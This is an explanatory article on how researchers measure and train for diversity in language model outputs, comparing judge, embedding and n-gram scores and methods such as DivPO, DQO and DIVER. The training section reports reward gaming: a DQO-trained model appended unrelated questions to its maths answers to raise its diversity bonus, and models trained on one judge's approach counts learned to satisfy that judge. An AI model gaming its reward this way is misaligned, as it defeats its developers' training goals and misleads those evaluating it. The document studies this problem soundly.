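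*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of score on the same outputs. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, rated each set of ten responses from 1 to 5. The embedding score was the mean pairwise distance between responses encoded with BGE-M3. The n-gram score was the fraction of each response's words outside any run of words shared with the other nine, averaged over run lengths from 5 to 12. The comparison covered 5,809 sets across 60 combinations of three models, four datasets and five sampling methods.

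The researchers also measured novelty, meaning how far a single response departs from the model's usual responses to the same prompt. The table shows rank correlations between the scores:

| Scores compared | Averages of the 60 combinations | Individual outputs | Individual outputs for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity: judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Diversity: judge and n-grams | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
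| Diversity: embeddings and n-grams | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Novelty: judge and embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Novelty: judge and n-grams | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Novelty: embeddings and n-grams | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

For diversity, agreement is only moderate on averages and somewhat lower on single sets. For novelty, the scores agree fairly well on which prompts bring out unusual responses but poorly on which of ten responses to one prompt is the most unusual.

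Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of score doesn't affect which methods look more diverse, but their figures only partly support this. When two kinds of score ranked the five sampling methods by diversity, the average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.60 to 0.65. Ignoring ties, this means the two scores put an average of 18% to 20% of the pairs of methods in opposite order. A large difference between methods will probably show up on every score, but a small one may not.

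When the researchers split the prompts in half at random, each diversity score's averages for the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97. Too few prompts therefore can't explain why the averages of different scores disagree, so the scores must respond to partly different properties. This check covers only averages, so random error could still explain some of the disagreement on single sets.

The judge is also a doubtful standard. Five LLM judges rated the same 95 sets for diversity, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed more on quality (0.59) and novelty (0.65). Gemini 3 Flash rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than each of the others and agreed with them least. A study that relies on one judge's diversity ratings should repeat them with another judge and, ideally, compare a sample with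 human ratings, which Chen and colleagues didn't collect.

The correlation also depended on the encoder. Across the 60 averages, the judge's diversity ratings correlated at 0.67 with BGE-M3 distances but only at 0.52 with distances from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the default encoder in the *diversity* package.

### Nonsense looks diverse

Random text scores very well on many diversity measures. Words drawn at random from a large dictionary rarely repeat, so a short sample has an n-gram diversity close to 4 and an expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) of about 1. Random characters also compress poorly. If they come from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard, each needs log₂ 95 = 6.57 bits, so gzip's compression ratio can't exceed 1.22, compared with 2.28 for the journalists' summaries.

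In Tevet and Berant's pilot, graduate students rated varied but badly written sets of answers as less diverse. The researchers therefore had crowd workers rate the quality of one answer before rating diversity, and told them to ignore quality in the diversity question. Without such a step, raters may give a model a low diversity score because its writing is clumsy, even when its ideas are varied.

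*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a similar split between automatic scores. As temperature rose, the embedding distance between responses kept growing, but GPT-4o mini's ratings of content diversity fell at the highest temperatures, where the text began to break down. Some of the increase in embedding distance evidently came from this breakdown rather than from greater variety. GPT-4o mini's lower ratings might reflect fewer recognisable ideas, or the text's poor quality might have lowered them, as it does with human ratings of diversity.

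The coherence term in Khoriaty and colleagues' score is an attempt to correct for nonsense. They tested it on artificial sets of ten texts, with these results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Set | Surprise aₙ | Coherence C | C × aₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Several kinds of text, with scrambled words | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Several kinds of text, coherent | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
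| Paraphrases of one text | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts mixed | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The correction moves random characters from the highest score to the lowest, but it fails for partly damaged text. Scrambled sets still score higher than coherent ones. Mixed sets score highest, because their good texts keep the average coherence fairly high while their bad ones remain hard to predict. This problem could arise in practice, since a model at a high temperature often produces some good answers and some broken ones.

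A measure of quality, in turn, can miss a lack of diversity. Many researchers treat low perplexity in generated text (generative perplexity) as a sign of fluency. In the table, C is the reciprocal of a perplexity computed per byte. It is almost the same for the paraphrases (0.58) as for the varied coherent texts (0.59), so perplexity alone would not reveal that the paraphrases repeat one another. Repetition within a text can even lower perplexity, because a model easily predicts a sentence it has just processed.

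### Reporting quality and diversity together

A gain in diversity means little if it comes from worse writing, so systems should be compared for diversity at the same quality. Slocum and colleagues used curves to make this comparison between DPO, the standard way of training on preferences, and their own method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL). DPO uses one penalty both to keep a model close to its starting point and to preserve variety, while SPL weights these two aims separately.

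The DPO model kept writing about a "Dr. Amelia" and her father when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied more and a diversity score would have improved, but one story ended in fragments of computer code.

For the main comparison, the researchers generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at a range of settings, then plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, giving nine plots. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried in six. Two of the quality measures are close to what the training optimised. One is a reward model trained on the same preference data, and the other measures how probable the responses are under the starting model. The third, the win rate on a separate chatbot benchmark, is therefore the most independent evidence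 of quality.

Matching quality can reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues developed SEPO, a method that searches for ten system prompts that make a model answer in different ways, and compared it with an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA. On open-ended requests, using scales from 1 to 5, the results were:

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA with no penalty for low quality | 2.69 | 4.69 |
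| GEPA with a moderate penalty | 3.63 | 2.56 |
| SEPO | 3.62 | 3.54 |

By diversity alone, GEPA without the penalty wins easily. At nearly equal quality, SEPO is ahead by about one point.

Some papers combine the scores into one number instead. Chen and colleagues use the harmonic mean of quality, diversity and novelty, which stays low if any of the three is low. The result can depend on how the scores are scaled. When the researchers divided each score by the best result, SEPO with Llama 3.1 came out slightly ahead of a method that asks for a new answer at each turn of a conversation, but it was slightly behind when they used the original ratings. Neither difference was statistically significant. A combined number also doesn't show whether a method gained variety or lost less quality, so readers need the separate scores too.

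## What happens when a diversity score becomes a training target

Post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike. To counter this, researchers use a diversity score to choose training examples, or add the score to the reward that training maximises. In both cases, the model may raise the score without adding much of the variety its developers want.

Ordinary preference training narrows a model's answers because it exaggerates small preferences. It maximises a reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Slocum and colleagues work through a case with two answers that the starting model is equally likely to give. If 80% of people prefer one, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. A typical β of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, so the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. Their Soft Preference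 Learning lowers this exponent and needs no diversity score.

### Choosing the training examples

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the "chosen" answer more probable relative to the "rejected" one. Developers usually pair the best answer with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how the pairs are picked. Their method is called DivPO:

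1. Draw many answers to each prompt from the model (100 in one experiment).
2. Score their quality with a reward model, which predicts human preferences.
3. Form two pools, one from the top of the reward range and one from the bottom. A setting called ρ gives the share of the range that each pool covers.
4. Choose the most diverse answer in the top pool and reject the least diverse one in the bottom pool.
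5. Train on these pairs with DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of a diverse answer: one with low probability under the model, one with rare words, and one that an LLM judge picks as the most unusual.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated 10,000 fictional characters, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The diversity score was the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. It was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. The paper reports the improvement over DPO as "45.6%", meaning percentage points. The score measures almost exactly what DivPO rewarded, since its training selected for rare names, cities and occupations. That does little harm here, because a wide range of names is the actual goal.

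The second experiment asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, 16 times per title:

| Training | Different words in 16 answers | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 74.6% comes from comparing DivPO's 54.3 words with DPO's 31.1, but that version of DivPO has a much lower win rate than DPO. At nearly equal win rates, the gain is about 10%. The reward model that decided the wins also helped choose the training pairs, so the quality figures aren't independent of the training either.

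Entropy, another of the paper's diversity scores, is the average improbability of the answers under the model. The DivPO version in the table selected answers by their improbability, so its higher entropy shows only that the training worked as intended. When the original model wrote one-paragraph stories around the keywords, DivPO with ρ = 30% produced 15% more different words than DPO. The sample stories include invented words such as "echoicism" and "Chimarera", which raise the count of different words.

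### Adding the score to the reward

For problems with a checkable answer, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

GRPO reinforces answers whose reward is above their group's average, and a diversity bonus changes which answers those are. If every answer in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal because the rewards are all equal, but adding a bonus reinforces the most unusual answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when the answers differ only in their bonus, a tiny bonus has as much effect as a large one.

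Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use embeddings for the bonus. Their method, DQO, rewards

log det(L + I),

where L is the table of cosines between the answers in a group and I is the identity matrix. The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more different directions. For two answers with cosine c, the bonus is ln(4 − c²), which is 1.10 if they are identical and 1.39 if they are perpendicular. Without I it would be ln(1 − c²), which drops to minus infinity for identical answers and makes training unstable. Two pairs of duplicates score 2.20 and four texts that are all 0.667 apart score 2.63, although remote-clique is the same for both sets.

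Chen and colleagues also trained a version on mean pairwise distance. They asked each model 100 times to recommend a city. The last column gives the effective number of cities, which is what the Vendi Score would be if different cities had perpendicular embeddings:

| Training | Recommendations | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
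| DQO | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

Training on mean pairwise distance produced answers dominated by two cities, as expected, since two distant clusters can produce a high score. However, this result comes from a single prompt, and the top two cities also make up 67% of DQO's answers.

When Chen and colleagues used DQO on school mathematics problems and the only other reward was for a correct final answer, the model learned to add unrelated text after its solutions. This made its answers more different from each other without losing the reward for correctness. For example, after working out how many coins Gretchen had, it added a multiple-choice question about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues tried scaling the diversity bonus by the answer's similarity to the prompt, but the model then followed a correct answer about Bobby's lunch breaks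 with a new puzzle about Bobby's dog. They fixed this by using a reward model that scores the whole response.

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), scores the diversity of answers by comparing either their text or their formulas. The text score is the average of 1 − BLEU between an answer and each of the others in its group. The formula score is the share of an answer's formulas that no other answer contains, so an answer with two unique formulas out of five scores 0.4.

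DIVER gives its diversity bonus only to correct answers. When Hu and colleagues gave it to all answers or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and accuracy dropped sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus doesn't change the optimal behaviour. But in their derivation, an answer's total bonus depends on its diversity, so if two correct answers are equally long, the more unusual one gets a larger bonus.

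With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the text version averaged 42.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the equation version averaged 43.0%, compared with 40.7% for an improved form of GRPO. Two related methods combine the rewards differently. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies quality by diversity so that neither dominates because of its scale, and *DSDR* (2026) averages an embedding score and a formula score, again for correct answers only.

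### Different wording or a different approach

More varied text doesn't necessarily mean more varied reasoning. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions can both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out, while a third factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3).

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (June 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues gave the name "approach-level diversity" to variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions count as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry.

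The researchers collected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs as using the same approach or different ones, and each pair received two labels. The two labels matched for 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of same and different pairs, guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the human labels are a rather weak standard outside algebra.

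Lee and colleagues compared these labels with cosine distance and with bigram distance, which is one minus the share of 2-grams that two solutions have in common. Two features of mathematical writing distorted both distances. One is shared setup text, such as restated conditions and standard first steps. For the median problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in 61% of all correct solutions. On problems with more overlap than that, both distances were much worse at detecting a change of approach.

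The other is rewording. Suppose two solutions with different approaches each contain 100 different 2-grams and share 60 from the setup. Their distance is 1 − 60/140, or 0.57. If two solutions with the same approach are worded so differently that they share only 50, their distance is 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. Lee and colleagues made small changes to same-approach pairs, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, and the reworded pairs were further apart than the original different-approach pairs. This was a hard test, because they reworded only the same-approach pairs.

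### Telling two approaches from three

To work with more solutions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. They matched on 62 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, but on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, where the researchers had decided the label.

They then tested five scores on sets of four solutions, measuring how often each score was higher for the set with one more approach. The scores were n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and a score that compares embeddings of individual reasoning steps. All five distinguished one approach from two well, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Cosine distance showed the same weakness with four other embedding models, and the pattern also held on harder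 olympiad problems.

Some of the drop comes from averaging over pairs. Four solutions form six pairs:

| Comparison | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|
| One approach and two | 0 and 4 |
| Two approaches and three | 4 and 5 |
| Three approaches and four | 5 and 6 |

The step from one approach to two changes four pairs, while each later step changes only one, so even a fairly good distance measure would struggle with the later steps. When Lee and colleagues tested distance measures on single pairs, the measures did about as well as they had at telling one approach from two, which fits this explanation. They were still far from reliable, and cosine distance did worst for all three models that wrote the solutions.

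### What the trained models gained

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters for 100 steps on a standard set of mathematics problems. They measured the diversity of approaches with Cov@16, the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. It uses the same sampling formula as HD-D, with approaches in place of words. If a model has 40 correct solutions to a problem, split 35, 4 and 1 among three approaches, a sample of 16 is certain to include the most common approach. It includes the other two with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.40, so Cov@16 is 1 + 0.88 + 0.40 = 2.28.

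| Training | Accuracy, 3B | Cov@16, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Cov@16, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.302 | 19.1% | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.786 | 37.1% | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.853 | 31.9% | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2% | 1.519 | 38.4% | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.884 | 39.4% | 1.573 |

DIVER maintained its own target scores throughout training, yet both versions used fewer approaches than the untrained model. On the 3B model, DQO and the equation version of DIVER scored slightly higher than GRPO, but the lead didn't hold up over three training runs. The averages were 1.707 for GRPO, 1.690 for DQO, 1.613 for DIVER's text version and 1.753 for its equation version, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.14. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the grouping, all four trained models scored between 1.71 and 1.79, compared with 2.13 for the untrained model. The diversity bonuses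 therefore show no clear benefit or harm relative to GRPO on this measure.

Lee and colleagues also found that 80.6% of the increase in DIVER's text score between steps 25 and 100 came from pairs of solutions with the same approach becoming less alike. This percentage depends on how common such pairs are. If 80% of all pairs share an approach and every pair moves apart equally, same-approach pairs will account for 80% of the increase. Still, little of the gain came from new approaches. The result for equations is clearer. The number of distinct equations rose sharply in sets of solutions with one approach and stayed roughly level in sets with two.

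The experiments cover only mathematics and small models, and they leave out the hardest problems because Cov@16 needs at least 16 correct solutions from every version of the 3B model. When training ran for 200 steps instead of 100, Cov@16 fell to 1.450 for GRPO, 1.587 for DQO and 1.453 for DIVER's text version. DQO kept the most approaches, but its accuracy was no higher than after 100 steps.

Losing approaches can make majority voting less accurate. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues took 16 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and chose the final answer by majority vote. Accuracy was 58.1% when all 16 followed one approach and 64.9% when they were split among four. GPT-5.2 generated the approaches. When GPT-4o-mini generated its own, its gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 69.8%.

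### Rewarding a judge's count

If word and embedding scores miss differences in approach, training can instead reward the judge's grouping of solutions by approach. Lee and colleagues trained the 3B model this way, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge. In one version, each correct solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions with one approach receive 2.83 in total, while two groups of four receive 4, so the bonus favours an even spread across approaches. A second version smoothed this formula, and a third used 1/n.

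| Training | Cov@16, training judge (Qwen) | Cov@16, separate judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| 1/√n, smoothed | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

The separate judge, GPT-5.2, counted fewer approaches in all three versions than in GRPO. They average 1.472, against 1.707 for GRPO over three runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Qwen judge counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 did in the untrained and GRPO models, but more in every model trained on the Qwen judge's own judgements. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models learned to satisfy that judge's preferences. The reward wasn't very effective even by the Qwen judge's count, in which only the smoothed version clearly beat GRPO.

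*Rewarding the Rare* reports a better outcome with a similar idea. A larger model from the same family groups the solutions, and the method multiplies each solution's learning signal in GRPO by a weight that shrinks as its group grows. On AIME competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had a 16.0% chance of producing at least one correct answer, averaged over attempt counts from 1 to 64, compared with 11.6% after ordinary GRPO training and 13.1% for the original model. Models trained with the method also covered more of the strategies that people had identified.

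The two results can both be true, because a model can solve more problems in repeated attempts without using more approaches. Lee and colleagues' 1/n version solved 66.2% of olympiad problems within 32 attempts, compared with 64.4% for GRPO, even though GPT-5.2 identified fewer approaches in the 1/n version's solutions.

### Choosing an independent check

If a model is trained on a diversity score, a better score shows that the optimisation succeeded, but not that the text became more diverse, because the model may have learned a shortcut. A different score helps only if the same shortcut doesn't improve it too. Chen and colleagues trained on an embedding-based score and reported improvements in distinct n-grams and Self-BLEU, but rewording improves all three.

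The DQO paper also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge and compared its ratings with people's on 18 prompts. People found DQO's answers more diverse than the baseline's on 17 prompts, and the judge did on 16. The paper calls the two sets of ratings highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from the published numbers is only 0.41. The judge was good enough to confirm that DQO's answers were generally more diverse, but not to rank individual prompts.

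The best available check on a claim about ideas or strategies is a judge model that comes from a different model family and played no part in training, backed by human labels. Lee and colleagues spent about $7 per model to group solutions to 150 problems with GPT-5.2. The human labels should come from the trained models' output. Lee and colleagues validated their judge on solutions by untrained base models, and its accuracy there may not carry over to text that training has shaped.

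People should label a mix of pairs from the diversity-trained model and an ordinarily trained one, without knowing which model produced each pair. Both models need the same number of training steps and several runs each. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Cov@16 had a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs. With that much variation, two single runs can easily differ by 0.2 by chance.
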